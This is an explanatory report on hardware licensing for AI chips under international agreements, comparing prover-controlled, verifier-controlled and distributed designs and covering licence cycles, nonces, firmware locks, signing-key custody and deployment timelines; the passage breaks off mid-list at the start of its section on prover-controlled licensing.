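# Licensing systems for AI hardware: prover-controlled, verifier-controlled and distributed designs

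## Hardware licences and the parties to an agreement

A hardware licensing system lets AI chips run at full capacity only while they hold a valid licence, which is a digitally signed message covering a particular chip or group of chips for a set time or amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chips slow down or stop until their operator obtains another. The first detailed proposals, in early 2024, were meant mainly to address chip smuggling. Researchers have since applied the idea to a harder case, in which states agree to limit their development of AI and want some assurance that the others are keeping to the limits.

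An agreement that relies on hardware licences has to settle who issues them. The issuer can also withhold them, so this choice helps determine who can stop the chips and what happens when a party leaves the agreement.

### Why agreements focus on chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects that only one party can hold at a time, and few companies can make the best ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML and a few others in fabrication equipment. It also notes that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for these chips would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

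In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) gives the usual argument that compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, because governments can keep advanced chips from a buyer; and quantifiable, because engineers can count the operations a chip performs.

These advantages may fade. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) deliberately plans for unfavourable conditions, in which algorithms get more out of each chip and training runs are spread over many small data centres. Either change would force an agreement to cover more hardware. Ansari adds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs may take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, and by then chip manufacture may be less concentrated.

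Outsiders can find a data centre in satellite images and roughly estimate its size from its power supply, but without help they cannot tell what the chips inside are computing. A state that wants others to believe it is keeping an agreement therefore has to take part in the checking.

### Prover and Verifier

Harack and colleagues use "Prover" for the party that must demonstrate its compliance and "Verifier" for the party that examines the evidence. In a licensing system, the Prover is the party whose hardware needs the licences. The Verifier may be a single state, a group of states or an international institution. Private companies currently do most AI development, so a state acting as Prover is responsible for much hardware it does not own.

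Suppose that states A and B agree not to train models above a certain size. When B asks what A's data centres have been doing, A is the Prover and B is the Verifier, and the roles swap when A asks about B's. Many agreements would put every member in both roles, so if the Verifier issues the licences, A licenses B's chips and B licenses A's. A chip supplier could use the same technology to license a buyer without anyone licensing the supplier, but the politics of that arrangement would be quite different.

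Both sides also have information they want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security: the openness that would prove a state's compliance may also leave it more exposed. A basic licence requires comparatively little openness. Its issuer needs to know which chips will run and for how much work, but doesn't need to see the model or its training data. More openness is needed if the agreement also sets conditions on what the chips may be used for.

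### The licence and its signature

A chip has to tell a genuine licence from a forged one, often while offline. Designers use public-key signatures for this, the same method that lets a phone or computer confirm that a software update came from its manufacturer. The Licensor is whoever can produce a valid licence, whether one party or several acting together. It starts with two mathematically linked numbers, a signing key *k* that it keeps secret and a public key *K* that it can give to anyone. To sign a message *m*, the Licensor computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*), which accepts the signature only if it fits both that exact message and that key pair. Changing one character of the licence makes the check fail, and no practical method is known for working out *k* from *K*.

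In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip stores the Licensor's public key in memory that its owner cannot alter. The licence states an amount of work and can name an individual chip, so that an operator cannot copy it to other chips. The chip contains nothing that would help an owner who takes it apart to write new licences. The two remaining ways around the system are obtaining the signing key and circumvention, which means making the hardware run without a valid licence.

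The key used to sign licences can be kept on a different continent from the chips that depend on it. One party can therefore hold the chips while another controls their licences, and the parties to an agreement can choose who has that control.

The lock can be on a pod instead of on each chip. A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips built to work together, and one licence could cover all of it. Harack and colleagues expect the models that most need governing to use many chips at once, and they consider the pod the more suitable unit in most cases.

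### Export licences, software licences and reports

Most news about "licences" for AI chips concerns export licences, which are government permissions to ship goods abroad. An export licence binds the exporter, and the chip does not check for it. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, announced that exporters would need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026). Exporters meet the conditions of such licences through promises and paperwork. For one class of chips sold to China, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists a certificate that the sale will not materially delay American orders, along with duties to identify downstream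 users and restrict resale.

None of this can stop a chip after it has left the port. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Hardware licences would have taken effect in China, when the chips had done all the work their licences permitted and nobody would renew them.

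O'Gara and colleagues state that the digital licence is unrelated to export approval, but a government could link the two. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier report from the same think tank, CNAS, suggested using updates to firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) to put a simple hardware licence on exported chips and tie it to the terms of the export licence.

Hardware licences are more like the product keys that unlock commercial software, a comparison CNAS makes itself. Intel's On Demand service already sells customers licences that switch on extra functions in processors they own. A company that cracks a product key risks a lawsuit, but under an agreement between states, a state that cracks its licensed chips might gain a military advantage. It can also work on them for months in its own laboratories. CNAS warned that commercial versions of these locks are not typically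 built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

Reporting mechanisms give an outsider information about a chip but leave it running, so if one shows that a chip is in the wrong country, somebody still has to act. One example is location verification, which CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses as a leading proposal for enforcing export controls. Another is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would have exporters establish where their chips are through inspections, company statements or location signals (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Legislators were still negotiating it within the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026 (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

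The licence also differs from the "AI kill switch" that American politicians proposed in 2026. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji) defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down a process that seems to be contributing to an ongoing harmful event. For a kill switch to work, somebody has to notice the event and send the order, and the order has to arrive. With a licence, the chips stop unless somebody issues a new one. An owner who disconnects the chips from outside networks may escape a remote shutdown order but will eventually run out of licences.

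### Checking before the computation runs

Under a reporting rule, a developer trains a model and files a report, and the other side then decides whether to believe it. If the training broke the agreement, the model already exists and is easy to copy. Under a licensing rule, the operator must hold a licence before the work begins, so the other side can ask questions before the model exists. Refusing a licence requires no sanctions or threats. Ansari distinguishes enforcement that prevents a violation from enforcement that imposes consequences after detection, and withholding a licence is preventive.

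A chip with a valid licence will train a forbidden model as readily as a permitted one, because it checks only the signature and the amount of work. Whoever grants the licence has to learn the purpose of the work by other means, so Harack and colleagues treat licensing as one component of a larger verification regime. They also assume that the Verifier can be sure no covered hardware is running secretly without a licence. If that assumption fails, even a complete record of licences could wrongly suggest that all the work is accounted for.

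A party other than the potential violator must also be able to refuse a licence. If a state licenses its own chips in full view of the Verifier, the Verifier can check sooner, because it sees each licence when it is issued, but only the state can refuse one.

The three designs that Harack and colleagues compare differ in who issues the licences. In Prover-controlled licensing, the Prover issues the licences and the Verifier can see every one. In Verifier-controlled licensing, the Verifier issues the licences and can withhold them. In distributed licensing, several parties share the power to issue licences and must act together under an agreed rule, such as any three out of five.

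The placements also differ in how they affect exit, meaning a party's open departure from the agreement, lawful or not. Exit is a separate problem from secret cheating, in which a party remains a member but tries to run chips unnoticed. The defences against secret cheating are a strong lock and a complete view of the licences. A state that leaves openly no longer needs to avoid detection, but it does need its chips to keep working. Whether they still work the following month depends on who holds the signing key and how hard the lock is to break.

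### From export control to treaty design

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models, and said it might exempt chips that had them from export controls. Two reports on the subject followed in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS on 8 January, proposed "operating licenses" enforced by a security module, a protected component that would block the chip unless its licence was up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and CNAS listed international agreements among the later applications. On 18 January Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, trace the proposal of licensing for AI governance to this report. Ansari summarises RAND's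 "offline licensing" scheme as one in which a chip whose licence expires falls back to 1% of its performance.

In an export-control scheme, the exporting side is the obvious issuer of licences. States that regard each other as equals have no obvious issuer, and later work in 2024 began to treat the choice as negotiable. That work concerned flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a secure processor beside the AI chip enforces rules that decision-makers can change without replacing the hardware. In July, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) listed compliance with a licensing scheme as a possible rule. A month later, *Interim Report* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed using flexHEGs for international governance. Ansari credits Petrie and colleagues with the suggestion that an operating licence could require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments.

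O'Gara and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that who should issue licences is mainly a policy question, and asked for technical work on licences that several parties issue together. That July, Harack and colleagues published the first comparison of prover-controlled, verifier-controlled and distributed designs. They observed that nothing in the technology requires the parties to put the Verifier in charge. Their comparison fills less than two pages and is more a sketch than a design, particularly on shared control, where they leave the choice of voting rule to others.

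No hardware licensing system is in force between states. The newest understandings between the United States and China, the two countries for which one would matter most, don't cover licensing. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that will work.

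In April 2026 Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing as still requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He classed approval by several parties as speculative, a less mature category, with open questions about how to manage the keys and what should happen when one signatory does not respond.

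## How a chip requests, checks and uses up a licence

O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts of a hardware licensing system: the licence, a meter that counts the work a chip does, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip once it has done the licensed amount. James Petrie has published two designs that combine these parts. His 2024 design is a firmware update for existing chips. His 2025 design adds small circuits to future chips, and its licence cycle is easier to follow.

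### One licence cycle

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of "security blocks" on each AI chip. Each block controls some operation that the chip cannot do without, and each runs its own licence check. For a single block, the cycle goes as follows:

1. The chip powers on. The block's usage allowance, a stored count of the work it will still permit, starts at zero, so the operation it controls is off.
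2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The chip's owner forwards the nonce to the Licensor.
4. If the Licensor approves, it signs a message containing the nonce and returns this licence to the owner, who passes it to the chip.
5. The block uses its built-in public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the licence matches the nonce. If it passes both checks, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
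6. Each operation takes one off the allowance. At zero the block halts the operation until another licence arrives.

The allowance is zero at power-on. Each valid licence adds a set amount to it, and each operation subtracts one. The block works only while the allowance is above zero.

The owner can safely carry messages between the block and the Licensor because the design treats everything outside the block as untrusted. An altered licence fails the signature check, and losing or delaying a licence only brings the chip closer to halting. The messages can therefore travel by any route, and the Licensor can be anywhere.

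A halted block disables only the part of the chip it controls. That might be some of the addition logic, or a junction that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. When enough of these parts stop working, the chip's results are useless.

### Why licences expire

Petrie makes the blocks stop by default because nobody can reliably deliver an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline. When licences expire, the holder needs messages to reach the chip, so isolating it doesn't help them keep it running. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go of it.

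The drawback is that a broken cable has the same effect on the chip as a refused licence. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a blackout, a data centre full of these chips would need new licences before it could resume work.

### A firmware lock for existing chips

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) aimed for the simplest lock that a manufacturer could release within a year. The lock relies on security features that many chips already have. Secure boot makes the chip start only with firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection records the lowest permitted firmware version in a counter that can only go up, so an owner cannot return to older firmware that lacks the lock. The chip also needs protected memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to change. Nvidia's public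 documentation for its H100 AI chip mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 also has protected memory, since rollback protection depends on it, but could not tell how much of it is free.

In this design the licence is a small signed file containing a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. At start-up the chip searches its memory for a licence with a genuine signature, the right device ID and a licence ID higher than any it has used before. It records the new ID, adds the cycles to its meter and starts counting down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for the next licence. The owner can store several in advance so that work continues without a break.

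Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. O'Gara and colleagues list energy, arithmetic operations and data transfers among the other things a meter could count. Petrie prefers clock cycles because all AI chips can count them, they correspond closely to time in use, and a chip with several clocks could compare them to detect tampering. Counting cycles also makes an allowance harder to save, because the clock normally keeps running while a chip is idle, when a count of operations would stop.

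The amount of protected memory on a chip limits how often the owner can renew its licence. One-time fuses are the more secure way to record used licences, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of five years would need licences lasting at least 18 days.

Petrie describes a fallback for chips without suitable memory. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data and waits for a signed reply. The 2025 design uses this method as standard.

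### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock depends on very few checks, and an attacker with good equipment may be able to bypass them. With security blocks, the attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits on every chip without damaging the logic around them. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design could still succeed if a laboratory unlocked a few.

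Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Most of these are in the circuit for checking signatures, which in a compact design has about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors per gate. The random-number generator needs only about 70 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the chip. Design and testing may be a bigger problem than size, since the blocks could complicate the chip's layout and a faulty one could stop a chip that has a valid licence.

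The manufacturer wires the Licensor's public key permanently into each block. This protects the key from tampering, but the parties have to choose it before the factory makes the chip. In the firmware design, the key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can change it later with a signed update.

The signature method is permanent too, so nobody could patch the circuit if somebody broke the method, perhaps with a quantum computer. Petrie therefore suggests including some blocks that work differently, among them a kind that uses no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each block of this kind and give the Licensor a copy. Each nonce would pick out 50 bits, and a valid licence would have to supply them. About 100 licences over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had seen them all would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which leaves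 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, combinations. At one guess a second, trying them all would take about a year. These blocks would need monthly licences instead of daily ones to keep the number of licences this low.

Ansari compares security blocks with the flexHEG approach, in which a single processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure enforces the rules. The processor is easier to protect than circuits spread across the surface of a chip, but it is a single point of failure. All the chip's data would also have to pass through it, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down. Ansari still favours the enclosed processor for international verification, and simpler methods for domestic rules in the near term.

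### Nonces and stockpiling

Suppose relations between two states deteriorate and one stops licensing the other's chips. If the licences are numbered files, as in the firmware design, the other state may have saved some. A chip with ten unused one-week licences can run for another ten weeks. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, the Licensor should demand signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier ones.

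Nonces prevent this kind of saving. The Licensor has nothing to sign until the chip generates a nonce, and the resulting licence works only with that nonce, so an owner cannot use a licence twice or copy it to another chip. A 128-bit nonce has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so repeats are extremely unlikely. Petrie assumes 36 trillion earlier licences, roughly what a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years if each block used two licences a day. A new nonce would have about a 1 in 10<sup>25</sup> chance of matching any of them.

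An owner might still try to build up the allowance itself. Petrie's rules don't cap it, so it could keep growing for as long as the Licensor kept answering requests. To prevent this, either the Licensor has to limit how often it signs, or the chip has to wait until its allowance is nearly gone before it generates another nonce. Any surplus would at least disappear when the chip lost power.

### Online and offline licences

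Online licensing requires a reliable connection between the chips and the Licensor, which allows quick and frequent renewals. Offline licensing works without one because somebody can carry the licences in on a storage device, which suits military sites and other facilities that keep their computers off outside networks.

The two terms describe how licences reach the chip. Once a licence has arrived, the chip can check it and count down without a connection. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes this as a slow loop, in which an authority goes online to decide whether to sign a new licence, and a fast loop, in which the hardware meters each use of the model locally.

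Nonces are less convenient for offline sites than numbered licences. With the firmware design, the owner can send the Licensor a list of device IDs, by email if necessary, and afterwards only has to bring licences in. With nonces, data also has to leave the site before every renewal. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 nonces of 128 bits each would take up 160 kilobytes. Either file is small, but random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a state might worry that somebody was using the requests to smuggle out secrets.

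### How long a licence should last

The licence period affects how soon a refusal takes effect and how long the chips can keep working through an accidental interruption. If a licence covers *T* days of continuous use and the owner renews it when *r* days remain, the chips can survive any interruption shorter than *r* days. If the Licensor stops signing immediately after a renewal, the chips can run for another *T* + *r* days. A one-week licence renewed two days early therefore gives a two-day margin against outages and up to nine days of use after the last signature. With a one-day licence renewed half a day early, the chips would stop within 36 hours of the last signature, but an outage of just over 12 hours could also stop them.

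Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should allow, because smaller licences need more frequent renewal.

If every block renewed its licence daily, a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion signatures a day, or about 116,000 a second. Officials could not review these requests one by one, so they would have to approve an owner or a site in advance and let a machine sign the renewals until they withdrew the approval.

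Frequent renewals make tampering harder to hide, because a chip being taken apart will probably miss one. The Licensor could respond to a late request with an inspection. But AI chips often break down, so a missed renewal is weak evidence of tampering without other information, such as the site's power use.

### Licensing a chip or a pod

Licensing whole pods reduces the number of locks. Nvidia sells racks containing 72 AI chips, and a million chips in racks of that size would make about 14,000 pods. The lock can be in the enclosure or in a gateway machine that handles the pod's outside connections, so the chips inside don't need special circuits.

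If somebody removes chips from a licensed pod, they leave the pod's lock behind, which they can't do with a lock inside each chip. Rebuilding a pod's enclosure is also likely to be easier than altering thousands of tiny circuits on every chip. A pod therefore needs seals, sensors and inspections to show that its chips are still inside.

Those protections make repairs harder. Replacing a failed chip means opening the enclosure, and the Verifier would probably want an inspector there. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether there is a secure way to update the list of chips permitted in a pod so that operators can replace broken ones. Pod licensing looks most practical under an agreement that already sends inspectors into data centres. It would do much less to control chips that a smuggler could take apart in private.

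### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates licensing built on the security features of current commercial chips as closer to use than purpose-built locks, but those features do not yet resist state attackers as well as a treaty would require.

The estimate of 18 months to four years for development comes from CNAS's January 2024 report. Ansari credits the same report with the further four years for wide deployment, for a total of five and a half to eight years. In *Part II*, a technical report on flexHEGs, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful in the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, these estimates would put the finish between the second half of 2030 and the end of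 2034.

The estimate for replacing older chips assumes the total computing power of installed chips keeps growing quickly. If growth slows, unlicensed chips will remain important for longer. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Much of that construction now seems likely to happen before chips with built-in locks are ready.

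Nvidia's recent steps concern where its chips are and don't require an operating licence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool for data-centre customers that could indicate which country their chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later it said certain overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

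### Chips already sold

A firmware update is the fastest option for chips already in use. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Owners would also have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law, or make it a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. Manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

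After the update, rollback protection keeps the old firmware from running, and the chip can produce a signed report of its current version. A state that had joined an agreement could show these reports to the Verifier. Any chips it had not declared would still have the old firmware and run without a licence, so the Verifier would need another way to find them.

Operators could also add hardware to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a monitoring processor into a spare expansion slot, or replacing a machine's network interface with one that can enforce rules. They think this could be especially useful for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips. An attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so the machine may also need a protective enclosure. A newsletter article, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, names Tamper Sec as a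 start-up developing physical protection that operators can add to existing servers.

CNAS intended its firmware licences for exported chips to be the first of several stages. Later hardware would show inspectors any signs of tampering, and the generations after that would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for inspections. Petrie expected the firmware and hardware versions to use identical licences, which would have let the Licensor keep a single process. However, the 2025 security blocks require a nonce in every licence, so a Licensor moving from firmware licensing to these blocks would have to issue both kinds of licence until the older chips went out of use.

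## What it means to control a licensing system

A state might be said to "control" a licensing system because it holds the signing key, because the licence server is on its territory, or because one of its companies writes the firmware that checks the licences. In commercial licensing, one company often has all of these powers. An agreement between rivals could divide them, which would make "control" ambiguous.

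The ambiguity affects existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found offline licensing in three. It judged only technical feasibility and set aside friction over sovereignty, where states would be most likely to disagree about who controls what.

### Six separate powers

The most important power comes from holding the signing key. *Resourced Authority* identifies the governing authority as whoever holds the key that the hardware trusts. The holder of the only copy can issue a licence that other parties object to or refuse one that they want. But if two states each have the complete key, each can license the chips but cannot stop the other from doing so.

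A party may be able to see every licence without being able to issue any. It can show that a licence exists by producing it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it is harder to show that nobody has issued one. Watching the licence server is not enough, because a Prover with another copy of the key could sign licences on any computer.

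The licence server receives requests and sends licences, but it need not contain the key. For his firmware lock, Petrie suggested that a regulator could sign the licences while the chip maker distributed them from its existing servers. He thought the maker should probably not decide who gets a licence, since it might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one.

Whoever physically holds the chips can stop them by cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat completely shutting down a monitored facility as a last resort that still works when other checks are inconclusive. The holder also decides which messages reach the chips and can attack their locks in private, but cannot sign a licence.

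The remaining powers are over the mechanism that checks licences. A party that can change the firmware may be able to remove the check. Whoever chooses the public key at manufacture determines whose licences the chip will accept.

The table defines each placement by who holds these powers. In a mutual agreement it applies twice, once to each state's chips.

| Power | Prover-controlled | Verifier-controlled | Distributed |
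|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the signing key | Prover alone | Verifier alone | Several parties, none able to sign alone |
| Seeing every licence issued | Prover as issuer, Verifier as observer | Verifier as issuer, Prover as recipient | Those who sign; others need a shared record |
| Holding the licence server | Either side or a third party | Either side or a third party | One or more hosts |
| Holding the chips | Normally the Prover | Normally the Prover | Normally the Prover |
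| Changing the firmware that checks licences | Neither side alone | Neither side alone | No party alone |
| Choosing the public key at manufacture | Maker installs the Prover's key; both sides check it | Maker installs the Verifier's key; both sides check it | Maker installs the agreed key or keys; all parties check them |

Each placement is named after whoever holds the signing key. Prover-controlled licensing also requires that the Verifier can see the licences, since otherwise the Prover would be running its own chips as it pleased. The entries for firmware and the public key are conditions that must hold for the name to be accurate.

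### When firmware overrides the key

Suppose the Prover signs its own licences, but the Verifier can rewrite the firmware that checks them. In Petrie's firmware design, the Verifier could then use an update to replace the public key, and the chips would reject the Prover's licences and accept somebody else's.

The Verifier would still have to get the new firmware onto chips that the Prover holds. If the Prover can keep its current version indefinitely, it can examine each update and decline any that would transfer control, so the system remains prover-controlled.

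Compulsory firmware updates can give control to a party that doesn't issue the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG processor could block its chip unless the owner regularly installed an update, perhaps every three months. The chips would then need both the Prover's licence and the Verifier's update, so either side could stop them. The Verifier could also put its own public key in the next update, and the Prover would have to accept the new Licensor or lose the use of its chips.

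The same problem can undermine a verifier-controlled system. If the Prover can install firmware that skips the licence check, the Verifier's refusal to grant a licence has no effect.

At present, secure boot generally gives manufacturers the power to approve firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that several companies make the components around an AI chip, and that many of these components run their own firmware. The parties therefore have to establish which component checks the licence and who signs that component's updates.

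For flexHEGs, Petrie and Aarne propose that the hardware accept an update only if enough of a set of named parties have approved it. They also allow updates to change the approval rules. Parties with enough votes to pass an ordinary update could therefore use one to give themselves more power over later updates. The design lets different types of update require approval from different parties, so an agreement could require wider approval for changes to the approval rules.

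### The chip maker and the public key

Petrie's security blocks keep their permanent public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are set by the pattern the factory prints on the chip. If the key were instead written into write-once memory after manufacture, somebody might write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

A public key printed into the chip in mask ROM is less flexible than one written later. If state A licenses B's chips and B licenses A's, the two sets of chips need different public keys, so the maker would have to print two versions and know which state each was for. Petrie also recommends separate keys for separate batches, so that a thief who steals one signing key can unlock only some of the chips. Each additional key would require another version of the mask ROM pattern. Writing the keys later would be easier, but both states would probably want inspectors to watch.

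Suppose the maker secretly adds a second public key and keeps the matching signing key. It can then license any of these chips without the other parties seeing. The official Licensor can no longer enforce a refusal, although the second key doesn't let the maker stop a chip that has a valid licence from the official Licensor. If the Prover can give the maker orders, the Prover can license itself in secret, even though everyone describes the system as verifier-controlled.

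To guard against hidden changes, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If 10,000 chips in a million contained the extra key, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided they recognised the change.

Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the flexHEG processor's design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of real chips. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the decision of any two. They warn that extra processors may increase the risk of a single compromised one sabotaging the chip.

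Imaging would not reveal that the maker had a copy of the official signing key, because the chip would still contain the expected public key. The Licensor can reduce this risk by generating the key pair itself and giving the maker only the public key.

### Vendor-hosted and customer-hosted servers

Nvidia already lets customers choose where the licence server runs for some of its software, including the software that lets virtual machines use its graphics chips. Customers can get licences from a cloud service that Nvidia hosts or run a licence server in their own data centre. Nvidia's *Integrating License Services* recommends the customer-hosted version for restricted or offline sites.

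A customer that hosts its own licence server can restart it and link as many as nine copies in case one fails, but the licences still come from Nvidia. The server is fully disconnected from Nvidia's licensing portal, according to Nvidia's user guide, so the customer has to download the licences from the portal and load them onto the server by hand.

The server's location does affect how quickly Nvidia could cut a customer off. Since version 3.4 of the system, the file that a customer downloads for its own server has been valid for three years. Depending on what it had bought, a customer with a new file might therefore keep working for up to three years after Nvidia stopped supplying licences. Nvidia can also monitor which licences are in use on its own cloud service, but not on a disconnected server.

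The lock itself would be too lenient for a treaty, because an operator might get a good deal of unlicensed work done in the first day. When Nvidia enforces these licences through software, a virtual machine without one starts at full capability. After 20 minutes, the system limits it to 15 frames a second and slows its other computing work. After 24 hours, the limit falls to three frames a second, and CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing, stops working.

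Intel On Demand put the lock in the processor itself, in fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server chips. The extra features for sale included circuits for compressing and moving data. According to Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand*, customers with Lenovo servers entered the processor's identification number on a website, then downloaded and installed an activation key made for that processor. According to Linux kernel documentation, the processor used a stored certificate to authenticate the activation data.

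Customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay according to use. A permanent licence gives the issuer no further power because the customer never has to renew it. Usage-based licences need a meter, and Intel (2022) described one in the processor that counted time. The processor could also produce verifiable evidence of its meter readings and active features. A Verifier could use such evidence to learn which licences a chip had received, even without access to the licence server.

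Intel seems to have abandoned the service. It archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the documentation from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Granite Rapids processors don't support the service. The reason appears to have been commercial, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers objected to paying again for circuits in processors they had already bought.

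### A Verifier's server on the Prover's territory

An agreement could use an arrangement like Nvidia's customer-hosted server, with the machine in the Prover's territory but the signing key held only by the Verifier. This would still be verifier-controlled licensing. The Prover could unplug the server, but that would only stop its own chips, which it could do anyway.

Hosting the server gives the Prover physical access to it. If the Verifier signs licences abroad and the server only passes them on, the Prover can take whatever licences are waiting there, which will be few if the system uses nonces. The arrangement is riskier if the server contains the signing key, because the Verifier then keeps control only while the Prover cannot extract or use the key. Petrie recommends storing keys in certified hardware security modules, protected devices that can sign a message without releasing the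 key.

The parties might guard the site like an embassy, with the Verifier's staff inside and the Prover, as host state, promising not to enter. If the Prover breaks that promise and seizes the building, control depends on what happened to the signing key. If the staff erased it in time, the Prover cannot sign new licences. If the Prover recovers it, the Prover becomes a Licensor for every chip with the matching public key. The Verifier can't cancel a public key built into the chips' circuits, and if the public key is in firmware, the Prover can refuse the update that would replace it.

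The host might also leave the key in place and force the staff to use it. The Verifier could guard against this by requiring a second approval from its own territory before the module signs anything.

Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With a backup at home, the Verifier could erase the copy at the site and still resume licensing if the dispute ended. Each backup also needs protection from theft. How much a departing state would gain from a seizure depends on the key, any stored licences and how long those licences last.

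### When the other side is the host

If the Prover's licence server is on the Verifier's territory, the Verifier can stop the Prover's chips by cutting off the server, even though the Prover holds the key and signs its own licences. The Prover could protect itself by keeping another copy of the key on its own territory. The Verifier would then have less reason to believe that it was seeing every licence, because the Prover could sign some with that copy.

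If a third country hosted the only server in a mutual agreement, it could block licences to both sides. The parties could reduce that risk by placing servers in several countries, as long as each server could handle all the requests on its own.

A host can also inspect what enters and leaves the site. A Prover may therefore prefer to have the Verifier's server on its own territory, where it can check that the server isn't sending out information about the Prover's data centres. A Verifier that hosts the Prover's server can more easily record the licences leaving it.

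Location therefore matters mainly because it determines what the host can seize, block or inspect. A server that holds no signing key and no stock of usable licences gives the host little to seize. If the server fails or the host blocks it, a courier can carry the requests and licences instead.

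## Licensing controlled by the Prover

When the Prover issues its own licences, the Verifier cannot refuse one. Harack and colleagues nevertheless think a Verifier could be confident under this arrangement that the Prover is keeping the agreement. The case for that depends on four premises:

1. The Prover's hardware cannot run without a licence.
2. The Verifier sees every licence that the Prover issues.
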